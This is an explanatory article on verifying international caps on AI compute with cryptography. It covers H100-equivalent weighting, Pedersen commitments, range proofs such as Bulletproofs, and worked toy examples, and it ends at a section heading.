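# Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation for checking limits on total AI compute

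## What is a compute cap, and why check one without seeing the parts?

A compute cap is an upper limit on the total AI computing capacity that a country or firm owns, or on the total number of operations that its hardware performs in a given period. "Compute" means the processing power of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Proposals for limiting AI often start with compute because chips are physical objects that outsiders can count, which makes them easier to control in a way that others can verify than data or algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, bases much of its case on this difference.

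Arms control treaties have long limited totals. START I, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side checked the other's totals by looking at individual weapons and sites. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the two governments exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their declared strategic arms under a classified agreement, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

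Governments and firms may not want to open their data centres in that way. Cryptography offers a partial substitute. A declarant (the state or firm that reports figures) can seal each figure so that it can't be changed, then prove to a verifier (whoever checks the claim) that the figures add up to no more than the cap, without revealing any of them.

### Adding up unlike chips

Counting chips is a poor way to measure total compute, because one model of chip can do many times the work of another. An agreement therefore needs a common unit and a weight for converting each type of chip into that unit. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia data-centre chip for AI work. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, define it as 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second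 on 16-bit numbers.

Their definition also gives the same quantity as total processing performance, or TPP, a measure that takes account of how long the numbers are:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of two accounts for the multiplication and the addition in each multiply-accumulate operation. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring twice as high just because it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip with a TPP of 7,912 would have a weight of one half, so 10,000 of them would add 5,000 H100-equivalents to a country's total.

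The H100-equivalent is a simplified unit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other properties matter for training, especially the amount of fast memory, but argue that they matter less than speed. They still include a separate memory limit in their definition of a large chip cluster. Two countries with the same total could get rather different use out of their chips.

A cap can limit either a stock, such as installed capacity, or a flow, such as the operations performed in a month or a quarter. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, notes that a threshold can apply to total operations (FLOP) or to processing speed (FLOP per second). A cap on installed capacity limits the total speed of the hardware in the country on a given date, whether or not it is switched on. Idle chips add nothing to the total under a cap on operations.

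Capacity sets a ceiling on operations. A country that ran 100,000 H100-equivalents at full speed for 90 days on 16-bit numbers would perform about 7.7 × 10^26 operations, and could not perform more without more chips. An operations cap does not limit capacity in the same way. A country with 300,000 H100-equivalents could comply with an operations cap sized for 100,000 by leaving two thirds of its chips idle, then break the cap on the day it turned them on. A capacity cap gives earlier warning of such a breach. It is also easier to check physically, since an inspector can count racks in an afternoon or a week, whereas checking operations requires logs of everything the chips did. The arithmetic for adding up hidden figures is the same for both caps.

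### Four sites, one cap

A country that has accepted a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents on installed capacity might have four sites, with 40,000, 25,000, 20,000 and 10,000. The total is 95,000, so the country complies with 5,000 to spare.

The existence of the sites is probably not secret. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, using their footprint, power draw and public reporting. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. All four sites in the example are large enough to find, but satellite pictures show less clearly how full each building is and which chips it holds.

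A rival who read the four figures would learn that 42 per cent of the country's capacity is in one place, which would be useful for planning sabotage, espionage or a strike. If the third site went from 20 to 30 at the next declaration round, the rival would also learn where the country was building and could guess for whom. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips at known sites, because others can more easily watch and disable them there. The country that owns the chips may disagree. Harack and colleagues call the general problem a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance may also make a state less safe. They regard it as the central political obstacle for some AI agreements.

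With the right proof even the total of 95 can stay hidden. The verifier learns only that it is no more than 100.

Checking the cap involves three separate questions:

- Do the declared figures add up to no more than the cap? Here they do, since 40 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 95.
- Are the figures true? If the largest site really holds 48, the real total is 103 and the country is in breach.
- Are the figures complete? An undeclared fifth site with 8 would do the same damage.

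Cryptography can check whether the declared figures add up, but it gives the same reassuring answer in all three of these cases because it works on what the country declared. Checking that the declaration is true and complete takes other evidence, such as inspections, sales records, power readings and intelligence. For rules on how states use AI chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, similarly separates verifying declared uses from showing that there are no undeclared ones.

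A proof about unverified numbers is still useful because inspectors can test the sealed figures. If an inspector later counts the chips at the second site, the country can open that site's figure for comparison and keep the other three sealed. It cannot change any of the four after learning which site the inspector picked.

### Three tools

A digital commitment works like a sealed envelope. The country could write each of its four figures on a slip of paper, seal each slip in its own envelope and leave the envelopes with the verifier. The verifier could not read the slips (hiding), and the country could not swap them (binding). A digital commitment has both properties but uses a long number instead of an envelope. With certain kinds, the verifier can also combine several commitments into a commitment to the sum of their figures without opening any.

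**Zero-knowledge proofs.** Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and she wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that their colours differ. Ben holds one ball in each hand, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and brings them out again. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million.

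A proof of this kind has three properties. Completeness means that Ben accepts a true statement if Ana follows the procedure. The term is unrelated to whether a list of sites is complete. Soundness means that Ana cannot make Ben accept a false statement except by enormous luck. Zero knowledge means that Ben learns nothing except that the statement is true. In each round he learns only whether he swapped the balls, which he already knew, so he still doesn't know which one is red.

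For a compute cap, the statement to prove would be that the numbers inside these four commitments add up to no more than 100. Ana and Ben need twenty rounds of conversation, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains in its definitions that a declarant can produce a single proof, which the verifier checks later without any exchange. The definitions add that for some systems, soundness holds only against a cheater with limited computing power, which deserves some attention when the possible cheater is a state.

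A country that knows all its own figures needs only commitments and a proof. Secure multiparty computation helps when several declarants share one cap and none of them may see the others' numbers. Suppose three firms hold 30, 20 and 15 thousand H100-equivalents. The first picks a random number from a very wide range, say 612, adds its 30 and passes 642 to the second. The second adds 20 and passes 662 to the third. The third adds 15 and returns 677 to the first, which subtracts 612 and announces the total, 65 thousand. Neither the second nor the third firm could work out another firm's holdings from the number it received.

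If the first and third firms in this protocol share the totals they saw, they can subtract 642 from 662 to get the second firm's number. The first firm could also lie about the result. Stronger protocols protect against these problems to different degrees, but each works only if the number of colluding participants stays within some limit.

Most work on zero-knowledge proofs for AI tries to prove that a particular model produced a particular output, which is a much larger task than proving a sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists one system, zkLLM, that takes up to 15 minutes on a data-centre chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Proofs about training are further off, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places cryptographic proof of training compliance among the mechanisms that do not yet exist at a standard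 fit for governance. These findings are a poor guide to how hard it is to prove a sum, because a model's pass involves billions of multiplications, while the four-site check involves three additions and a comparison.

### How things stand in December 2026

Any compute cap that mattered would have to include the United States and China, and their talks have not yet covered compute. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments set up a regular exchange that Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the key passage from each government. They would exchange views on risks and benefits and open a channel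 for reporting AI incidents, but neither passage mentions a limit on compute.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations a little on 10 November by saying that the United States and China would also trade best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, and at the same briefing he pressed for more data centres in the United States, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with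 Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. None of these accounts of Shenzhen mentions a formal session of the Dialogue or any cap. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

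Researchers have gone much further than governments, but most of them would limit something other than a national total. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Their draft sets no ceiling on how many chips a country may own. A limit on runs is very different from a limit on the total, since the example country, running its 95,000 H100-equivalents at half speed on 16-bit numbers, would perform 10^24 operations in about six hours. To enforce the limit on runs, the draft would require states to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility and to send an international technical body a register of these clusters, updated at least every 90 days. The register would list location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers where available and the connections between chips. That body could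 easily compute a total from the register, but only after seeing the details of each registered cluster.

Other plans also target training runs or dangerous development in general. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs beyond a critical threshold by controlling the chip supply or the hardware itself. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would set up a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

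Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) comes closer to a system of declared totals. Hardware holders would report their computation to national agencies and to a new international agency, which would agree limits with the signatories and could lower them later. It would probably have to lower them as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year, so after a year an unchanged cap would allow roughly the capability that a cap three times as high had allowed before.

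Both the Oxford Martin and the RAND reports treat secrecy as important. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they outline would put purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and add a mutually verified data centre that runs privacy-preserving computations. Confidence in this scheme would come largely from equipment and a building that both sides had checked. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, from security features on the chips to whistleblowers and national intelligence, and warn that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". By confidentiality they mean chiefly the protection of models, data and code, rather than the number of chips at a site.

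Compute accounting is the closest published idea to checking a hidden total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets others verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that secure hardware would issue a receipt for each workload, and a developer could merge its receipts into one claim, such as having trained no model above some FLOP threshold. Like a check on a hidden total, this sums separately certified parts. But it concerns what the chips did, whereas a capacity cap concerns how many there are, and it needs trusted hardware, which a list of site totals does not.

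No published design appears to use commitments, zero-knowledge proofs or multiparty computation to show that a hidden total of AI compute is within a cap, though a brief search could easily miss a working paper, and governments do not publish everything. The designs in the following sections therefore combine existing techniques that cryptographers developed for other purposes, such as digital currencies and wage statistics.

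## How can hidden numbers be shown to add up to no more than a cap?

The country seals each site's figure in a type of commitment that anyone can add to others without opening it. It must then prove that none of the sealed figures is negative, because one negative figure could cancel out any amount of excess. Cryptographers worked out both steps for confidential payments in digital currencies, which pose the same problem with coins instead of chips.

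### Pedersen commitments

The usual choice is the Pedersen commitment, which the Danish cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991. To seal a number x, the country picks a random blinding value r, keeps both to itself and publishes

C = g^x × h^r

Here g and h are two fixed, public elements of a group, which is a set where multiplying any two elements gives another element of the set. Suitable groups have a prime number of elements, called the group's order. Raising g to the order gives 1, so exponents wrap around at that number, like hours on a clock. To open the commitment later, the country reveals x and r, and anyone can recompute C and check that it matches.

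C hides x because the blinding value r is random, which makes C equally likely to be any element of the group, whatever x is. For every possible x, exactly one r would have produced the same C, so a rival who sees C cannot rule out any figure, even with unlimited computing power.

Other pairs that fit C exist, but the commitment is still binding because the country cannot find them. Suppose it had two, x with r and x' with r'. Then g^(x − x') would equal h^(r' − r), and dividing one difference by the other would give the logarithm of h to base g, which is the number a for which g^a = h. Nobody knows a practical way to compute such logarithms in a large, well-chosen group on an ordinary computer, although a large quantum computer could do it. Binding therefore depends on the assumption that computing these logarithms is hard (the discrete logarithm assumption), whereas hiding depends only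 on a good source of random numbers.

Bünz, Bootle and colleagues point out in *Bulletproofs* (2017) that no commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. They think binding matters more for a currency, because someone who could break it would create money unnoticed, while lost secrecy harms only the people whose payments are revealed. Hiding might matter more for a compute cap, because a rival can store the commitments for decades and attack them with the computers of that time, while a country gains little from learning to forge a commitment years after inspections have ended.

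The property that makes these commitments useful for a cap is that multiplying them adds the hidden numbers. Alimi (2021), in *On the Use of Pedersen Commitments for Confidential Payments*, writes it out:

(g^x1 × h^r1) × (g^x2 × h^r2) = g^(x1 + x2) × h^(r1 + r2)

The right-hand side is a commitment to x1 + x2 with the blinding value r1 + r2. Whoever does the multiplication doesn't need to know any of the four numbers.

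### The four sites in a toy group

Remainders after division by 2039 contain a group small enough to follow with a calculator. The powers of 4 run through 1,019 different remainders before they return to 1, so the order is 1019. Let g = 4 and h = 9. The example country has four sites, with figures in thousands of H100-equivalents, and chooses the blinding values 3, 5, 2 and 7. (Real ones would be random and enormous.)

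| Site | Figure x | Blinding value r | Commitment 4^x × 9^r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3 | 778 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 465 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 1738 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 1093 |

For the first site, 4^40 leaves a remainder of 1917 and 9^3 is 729. Their product leaves 778.

The verifier sees only the last column. It multiplies the four commitments together, taking the remainder after each multiplication, and gets 867, then 25, then 818. If the country is willing to reveal its total, it announces the sum of its figures, 95, and the sum of its blinding values, 17. The verifier computes 4^95 × 9^17, which also leaves a remainder of 818, so it knows that the four sealed figures add up to 95. It cannot work out the separate blinding values from 17, because many sets of four have the same sum.

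A group this small gives no security. Anyone who tries the powers of 4 in turn will find that 4^515 leaves 9, so the logarithm of h, which nobody should know, is 515. With it the country can open its first commitment as 60 instead of 40, because 4^60 × 9^92 also leaves 778. Real systems use elliptic-curve groups of order roughly 2^256, where the best known attacks take about 2^128 steps and a commitment takes up 32 bytes.

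A large group gives no protection if someone chose a secret number a and set h = g^a, because that person already knows the logarithm. Both sides therefore need to see how h was chosen. Bünz and colleagues suggest deriving the public elements from a short seed with a hash function, a scrambling procedure whose output nobody can control. Two governments could agree to use the title of their treaty as the seed, and each could repeat the calculation on its own machines.

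Omitting or reusing blinding values would also give information away. Without a blinding value, a commitment to 40 is just 4^40, or 1917, and a rival could recover the 40 by trying every figure from 0 to 100. Reusing a blinding value would reveal how much a figure had changed. If the third site grew from 20 to 30 between declaration rounds and the country kept the blinding value 2, dividing the new commitment by the old would leave 4^10, or 530, and the rival could find the growth of 10 by the same kind of search. Each figure therefore needs a fresh blinding value in each round.

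### The wraparound cheat

Adding commitments is not enough to check a cap, because exponents wrap around at 1,019, which makes 974 equivalent to −45. Suppose a country has sites of 60, 40, 30 and 10, for a total of 140 against a cap of 100. It declares all four truthfully but adds a fifth entry of 974 for a site that does not exist. The five entries sum to 1,114, which wraps around to 95. When the verifier multiplies the five commitments, it gets a valid commitment to 95, which is under the cap and which the country can open.

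The fifth commitment does not look unusual, because a commitment hides a false figure as well as a true one. Using a larger group does not prevent the cheating, because the country can enter p − 45 in a group of any order p.

Digital currencies would face the same fraud without a safeguard. In a confidential transaction, a payment method that Bünz and colleagues credit to the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell, each amount is hidden in a Pedersen commitment. Anyone can check that the payment creates no money by comparing the product of the incoming commitments with that of the outgoing ones. Suppose a user with 5 coins pays 105 to herself and −100 to an address she will never use again. The payment passes the check because the outgoing amounts still total 5, but she is now 100 coins richer. Couteau, Klooß and colleagues, in *Efficient Range Proofs with Transparent Setup from Bounded Integer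 Commitments*, describe this as a way to print money and name range proofs as the defence.

A range proof is a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies between two stated bounds. In the toy example the country would have to prove two things:

- Every entry lies between 0 and 127.
- The cap minus the total lies between 0 and 127.

The upper bound is 127, the largest number that seven binary digits can express, because range proofs work most naturally with powers of two. It doesn't depend on the cap, which appears only in the statement about the total.

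The verifier can make a commitment to the remaining headroom itself. It computes 4^100, which reduces to 1153, and divides by the product of the site commitments. For the honest country, that product is 818 and the result is 1330, because 818 × 1330 also reduces to 1153. This is a commitment to 100 − 95 = 5, with a blinding value of −17. The country then proves that the value hidden in 1330 is between 0 and 127, without revealing that it is 5.

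The dishonest country cannot prove that 974 lies between 0 and 127. If it drops the false entry, its headroom is 100 − 140 = −40, which is 979 on the circle and also out of range.

The circle has to be long enough for the number of entries. Eight sites of 124 each would add up to 992, almost ten times the cap, but 100 − 992 is −892, which is the same as 127 on a circle of 1019, so both proofs would pass. With these bounds, the toy group is safe for up to seven entries. In a group of order 2^256 with 32-bit entries, cheating this way would take more than 2^220 sites.

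### Range proofs, digit by digit

The oldest method proves that a number is small by showing that a few binary digits are enough to write it. For the first site, with its 40, it goes like this:

1. The country writes 40 in seven binary digits, 0101000 (that is, 32 + 8), and commits to each digit separately.
2. The verifier raises the commitment for the units digit to the power 1, the next to the power 2, then 4, and so on up to 64, and multiplies the results. This gives a commitment to the number that the digits spell. The country has chosen the digits' blinding values so that the product comes out as exactly 778, its original commitment.
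3. The country proves that each of the seven commitments contains either 0 or 1.

Without the last step the country could put 974 in the units place and zeros everywhere else. With it, the number can't exceed 127.

To prove that a digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which, the country can use a three-message exchange called a Sigma protocol. If the digit is 0, its commitment B is h^r, and the country needs to show that it knows r. It picks a random number a and sends A = h^a. The verifier answers with a random challenge c. The country replies with z = a + c × r, and the verifier checks that h^z = A × B^c. The reply reveals nothing about r because the random a masks it. A country that did not know r could choose a first message that would pass for one particular challenge, but it could not predict which challenge the verifier would send.

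If the digit is 1, the same exchange works for B divided by g. The country runs the exchanges for B and B/g at the same time, and their two challenges must add up to the single number that the verifier sends. The country can therefore choose one challenge in advance and fake the exchange for the value the digit does not have, but it must answer the other challenge honestly. The two exchanges look alike to the verifier, who learns only that one of them was real.

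Nobody has to sit through this conversation in practice. The country computes each challenge itself by hashing the messages so far, a technique known as the Fiat-Shamir heuristic, and sends the whole record as one file. It cannot pick a convenient challenge, because changing a message changes the hash. (Implementers have sometimes left something out of the hash and so let false proofs through.)

The digit method is sound and simple, but its proofs are large because every digit needs its own commitment and small proof. In the confidential transactions that Bünz and colleagues set out to improve, a payment with two hidden amounts of 32 binary digits took up 5.4 kilobytes, including 5 kilobytes of range proofs. At that rate, a thousand sites proving one amount each would need about 2.5 megabytes. A treaty body that receives one declaration each quarter could easily handle that, but proofs of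 this size were a serious burden for currencies, where every participant stores every payment.

### How Bulletproofs shorten the proof

Bulletproofs, which Bünz and colleagues introduced in 2017, still use binary digits but prove everything about them in a single proof. The proof's length grows with the logarithm of the number of digits, so doubling the digits adds only a small fixed amount.

The saving begins with the commitments. In place of one for each digit, the country makes a single commitment to the whole list, using a separate public element for each position:

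A = h^α × g1^a1 × g2^a2 × … × gn^an

Here a1 to an are the digits and α is the blinding value. A is a single group element, however long the list is. It also commits to a second list, using another set of public elements, in which each entry is the corresponding digit minus one.

The country now has to show that the digits form the hidden number, that each entry in the second list is one less than its partner in the first, and that each pair multiplies to zero. If b × (b − 1) = 0, then b is either 0 or 1, so these conditions check everything the digit method did. An n-digit number requires 2n + 1 conditions, or 65 for 32 digits.

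The verifier supplies random numbers that are used to merge the 65 conditions into one. To check that a long list contains only zeros, it is enough to multiply its entries by successive powers of a random number y and check that the results add up to zero. If any entry isn't zero, the sum almost certainly won't be zero, because the chance of a false pass is at most n divided by the order of the group, where n is the length of the list. The merged condition is a claim about an inner product, which is calculated by multiplying two lists of equal length entry by entry and adding the results. The country adds random masks to both of its lists, so it could hand over the masked lists without exposing a digit.

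Sending the lists would still take two numbers for every digit, so the country folds them instead. Folding is easiest to follow with ordinary fractions and no masks. The number 5 has the binary digits 1, 0, 1, 0, starting from the units, and the place values are 1, 2, 4, 8. The inner product of these two lists is 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 5.

The country cuts both lists in half and computes two cross products. The left half of the digits (1, 0) with the right half of the place values (4, 8) gives 4. The right half of the digits (1, 0) with the left half of the place values (1, 2) gives 1. It commits to these two numbers, and only then does the verifier send a random challenge, say 2. The country now folds:

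- digits: 2 × (1, 0) + ½ × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0)
- place values: ½ × (1, 2) + 2 × (4, 8) = (8.5, 17)

The inner product of the shorter lists is 2.5 × 8.5 = 21.25. The verifier can predict this from the original claim and the cross products, since 5 + 2² × 4 + 1 / 2² × 1 = 21.25. If the country had claimed 6 instead of 5, the prediction would have been wrong for all but a few of the roughly 2^256 possible challenges in a real group. The country could not have adjusted the cross products to fit, because it committed to them before it saw the challenge.

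The lists of four are now lists of two. Another fold would leave single numbers, which the country would send to the verifier. The verifier folds the public elements in the same way, so the commitment still matches the shorter lists. A list of 32 needs five folds and a list of 64 needs six, and the country sends two group elements for each fold.

A proof for an n-digit number contains 2 × log2(n) + 9 elements of about 32 bytes each. A 32-digit number therefore needs 19 elements, or 608 bytes, and a 64-digit number needs 672 bytes. Such a proof took about 2,500 bytes in the older transactions.

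The country can cover several numbers with one proof by joining the digits of all its entries into one long list. A proof for m entries of n digits each needs 2 × log2(m × n) + 9 elements, so doubling the number of sites adds 64 bytes.

The currency Monero, which hides payment amounts, switched to Bulletproofs on 18 October 2018. According to Tari Labs, a digital-currency developer, the average payment took up about 73 per cent less data afterwards. The survey *SoK* (Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues, 2024) describes Bulletproofs as the most widely used range proof in practice. Currencies have therefore tested the method where anyone who broke it could have profited at once, which is better evidence than a laboratory test. A compute cap differs in an important way, because the country itself supplies each site's figure, whereas the amounts going into a payment are outputs of earlier payments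 that the network has already checked.

### What a plain sum costs

Nobody appears to have timed these proofs on compute declarations, but timings for payments also apply because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the numbers count. Christ and colleagues ran a Rust Bulletproofs library on a 24-core AMD server processor and took the median of 100 runs. A proof for one 32-bit number took 6.32 milliseconds to make and 1.37 to check. For a 64-bit number, the times were roughly twice as long, at 11.96 and 2.51 milliseconds. Bünz and colleagues likewise state that both times grow in proportion to the number of bits.

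Thirty-two binary digits reach about 4.3 billion. A country that counted in hundredths of an H100-equivalent could declare sites of up to 43 million H100-equivalents, which leaves plenty of room. Combining the size formula with the timings of Christ and colleagues gives estimates for three sizes of declaration:

| Sites | Entries in the proof | Proof size | Site commitments | Time to prove | Time to check |
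|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 864 bytes | 320 bytes | 0.1 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 100 | 128 | 1,056 bytes | 3.2 kilobytes | 0.8 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 1,248 bytes | 32 kilobytes | 6.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

The number of entries, including the headroom, is rounded up to a power of two, as the folding requires. A country with ten sites would therefore have 16 entries, five of them spare. It could fill the spare entries with commitments to zero, which look like any other commitment, so that a rival could not count its sites by counting commitments.

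Most of these times are probably too high. Christ and colleagues also quote a test of Bulletproofs that used a processor's vector instructions, which carry out several calculations in parallel. Proving a 64-digit number took 6.5 milliseconds, roughly half the time they measured themselves, and checking the proof took 0.94 milliseconds, roughly a third of their time. Checking also takes less time per entry as proofs grow, because the verifier can do all its exponentiations in one combined operation. In tests by Bünz and colleagues, a verifier already checking other proofs took about as long to check each additional proof covering 16 numbers as to check 16 ordinary digital signatures.

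With about 30 or more sites, the commitments take up more space than the proof. Bünz and colleagues found the same for a currency exchange with two million customers, where the commitments would take up 62 megabytes and the range proofs less than 2 kilobytes. Even a thousand sites produce less data than a typical photograph, and a laptop could do either side's computation. Data size and computing time are therefore no reason to prefer one proof system to another for a quarterly declaration, and a better reason is what each system requires the two governments to trust.

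### Alternatives to Bulletproofs

Some range proofs use commitments over the integers, where the country can't exploit the wrapping round of exponents. These commitments use a group whose order, the number at which exponents wrap round, is unknown to the country. The group typically consists of remainders after division by the product of two large secret primes. Without knowing the order, the country can't find the counterpart of 974.

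The country could still commit to −45 itself, so it has to prove that each entry is not negative. Every whole number from zero upwards is a sum of four squares (Lagrange's theorem), and no negative number is. The country therefore commits to four roots and proves that their squares add up to the hidden number. For the headroom of 5, it can use 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² + 0². With ordinary Pedersen commitments, −45 would pass this test, because it is equivalent to 974, which is also a sum of four squares (30² + 8² + 3² + 1²).

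The weak point is the secret primes, because a country that knew them could open its commitments to more than one value, as *Integer Commitments, Old and New Tools* (Haitner, Lindell and Makriyannis, 2025) explains. The country must not choose the other parameters itself either, but the verifier can't choose everything, because badly formed parameters may weaken hiding. The usual solution is a trusted setup, which generates the public parameters once and must leave nobody holding the secret by-product. The same paper describes a more efficient way to check parameters, which guarantees a slightly weaker form of hiding.

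They also describe simple range proofs over the integers with some slack, meaning that a cheater can pass with a value somewhat outside the stated interval. This is harmless in many uses, but not when proving that a country's headroom is not negative, because even a value slightly below zero breaches the cap. A cap would need the tight version with four squares, which takes more computation.

Couteau and colleagues use sums of squares without secret primes by adapting ordinary commitments to bind to whole numbers within a limited range. Their method needs 501 bytes for a 32-digit number, compared with 608 for Bulletproofs, and by their count of operations it takes less than a tenth as much computing. Christ and colleagues caution that a cheater might commit to a fraction instead of a whole number, which matters in some applications, and that the scheme needs unusual curves that optimised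 libraries don't support.

Polynomial-based proofs combine all the figures in one polynomial. *DekartProof* describes a design in which this polynomial equals the first site's figure at one point, the second site's at another, and so on, and a single commitment seals the whole polynomial. The country then makes another polynomial for each binary digit of the figures. The polynomial for the units digit, for example, equals 0 or 1 at each site's point. The country must prove that every digit polynomial takes only these two values at the sites' points, and that the digit polynomials, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on, add up to the original polynomial's values there.

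The verifier can test both claims at one random point, because two different polynomials of modest degree agree at only a few points. In one version the proof's size depends on the number of digits and not on the number of sites, which would suit a declaration with very many entries. But with only one commitment there are no site commitments to multiply, so the country would have to prove the total separately.

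Polynomial proofs often use the KZG commitment scheme, which needs a trusted setup. Christ and colleagues measured a KZG range proof at 576 bytes for any range up to 64 digits. It took 12.6 milliseconds to make, about the same as a Bulletproof. Checking it took 5.7 milliseconds, more than twice as long as for a Bulletproof. Many participants can carry out the setup together, as they did for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that no single party ever holds the secret. Two rival governments could take part in such a setup, but each would have to be satisfied that it was done properly. With Bulletproofs, they need only recompute some hashes. Since KZG saves only a few hundred bytes, Bulletproofs look like the better fit for a plain sum. Newer designs without a trusted setup are still appearing, including *VeRange* (Zhou and Chau, 2025), which was built to make checking more efficient.

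The commitments in HashWires, the fastest scheme in the survey by Christ and colleagues, cannot be combined into a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers. In the scheme's basic form, the commitment to x is a random starting value hashed x times. To prove that x is at least t, the owner reveals the value after x − t rounds, and the verifier hashes it t more times and checks that the result matches the commitment. Checking takes about a hundredth of a millisecond or less, but the proof is only sound if a trusted issuer made the commitment properly. An inspector who had counted a site's chips could act as that issuer and let the country prove facts about that one site.

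General-purpose proof systems can also show that a hidden number lies within a range. A SNARK is a short, quickly checked proof that a computation on hidden data was done correctly. In the popular SNARK system Groth16, a proof for a 64-digit range takes only 192 bytes. In the same tests, making the proof took about 34 milliseconds, nearly three times as long as with Bulletproofs, and Groth16 too needs a trusted setup. It is more complex than necessary for adding four numbers, but starts to be worthwhile when an agreement's rules require more than a sum and a few range checks.

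## How can one proof cover different chips and a limit on each site?

The four sites in the example declared their figures in H100-equivalents, so the country had already converted its chip counts in private, and the verifier had to trust that it used the agreed weights. The country can remove the need for that trust by sealing the chip counts instead, with one commitment for each chip type at each site. The verifier then applies the weights to the sealed counts itself.

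### Weighted sums

Raising a Pedersen commitment to a power multiplies the number inside it. If C = g^n × h^r hides a count of n chips, and w is the public weight of that chip, then

C^w = g^(w × n) × h^(w × r)

which is a commitment to w × n. Multiplying these powers together over every site and chip type gives a commitment to the weighted total:

T = g^(sum of all w × n) × h^(sum of all w × r)

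The weights have to be whole numbers. A fraction such as 0.15 does have a counterpart among the exponents, but it would turn most chip counts into enormous numbers. Negotiators can avoid this by multiplying the weights and the cap by the same factor. (The Montreal Protocol already uses weighted totals, for gases that damage the ozone layer.)

Suppose the country owns two kinds of Nvidia chip, the H100 and the weaker H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls. An H20 has about 15% of the processing performance of an H100. If we count in twentieths of an H100-equivalent, each H100 has a weight of 20 and each H20 has a weight of 3. We use the same toy group as before, with g = 4, h = 9 and remainders after division by 2039.

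| Site | Chip | Chips (tens of thousands) | Weight | Blinding value | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | H100 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 222 |
| North | H20 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 699 |
| South | H100 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 987 |
| South | H20 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 111 |

For the northern site, the verifier raises 222 to the power 20, which leaves a remainder of 871, and 699 to the power 3, which leaves 1638. Multiplying 871 by 1638 leaves 1437, a commitment to 5 × 20 + 4 × 3 = 112. The same steps for the southern site give 563, a commitment to 70. Multiplying 1437 by 563 leaves 1587, a commitment to the weighted total of 182.

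A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 200 in these units. The verifier divides 4^200, which leaves 2020, by 1587 and gets 1818. The result is a commitment to the headroom of 18, or 9,000 H100-equivalents, so the country's total is 91,000. As before, the country has to give range proofs for the headroom and for every count.

Weights reduce the protection against wraparound because they make the total larger. If each count lies between 0 and 15, the weighted total of these four entries is at most 690, so an excess can't wrap around the circle of 1019 into a headroom range of 0 to 255. If the weight of 20 were 200, it could. The groups used in practice are much larger than they need to be to prevent this, since a 32-bit count times a 32-bit weight has at most 64 bits and the group's order has about 256.

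### A limit on each site

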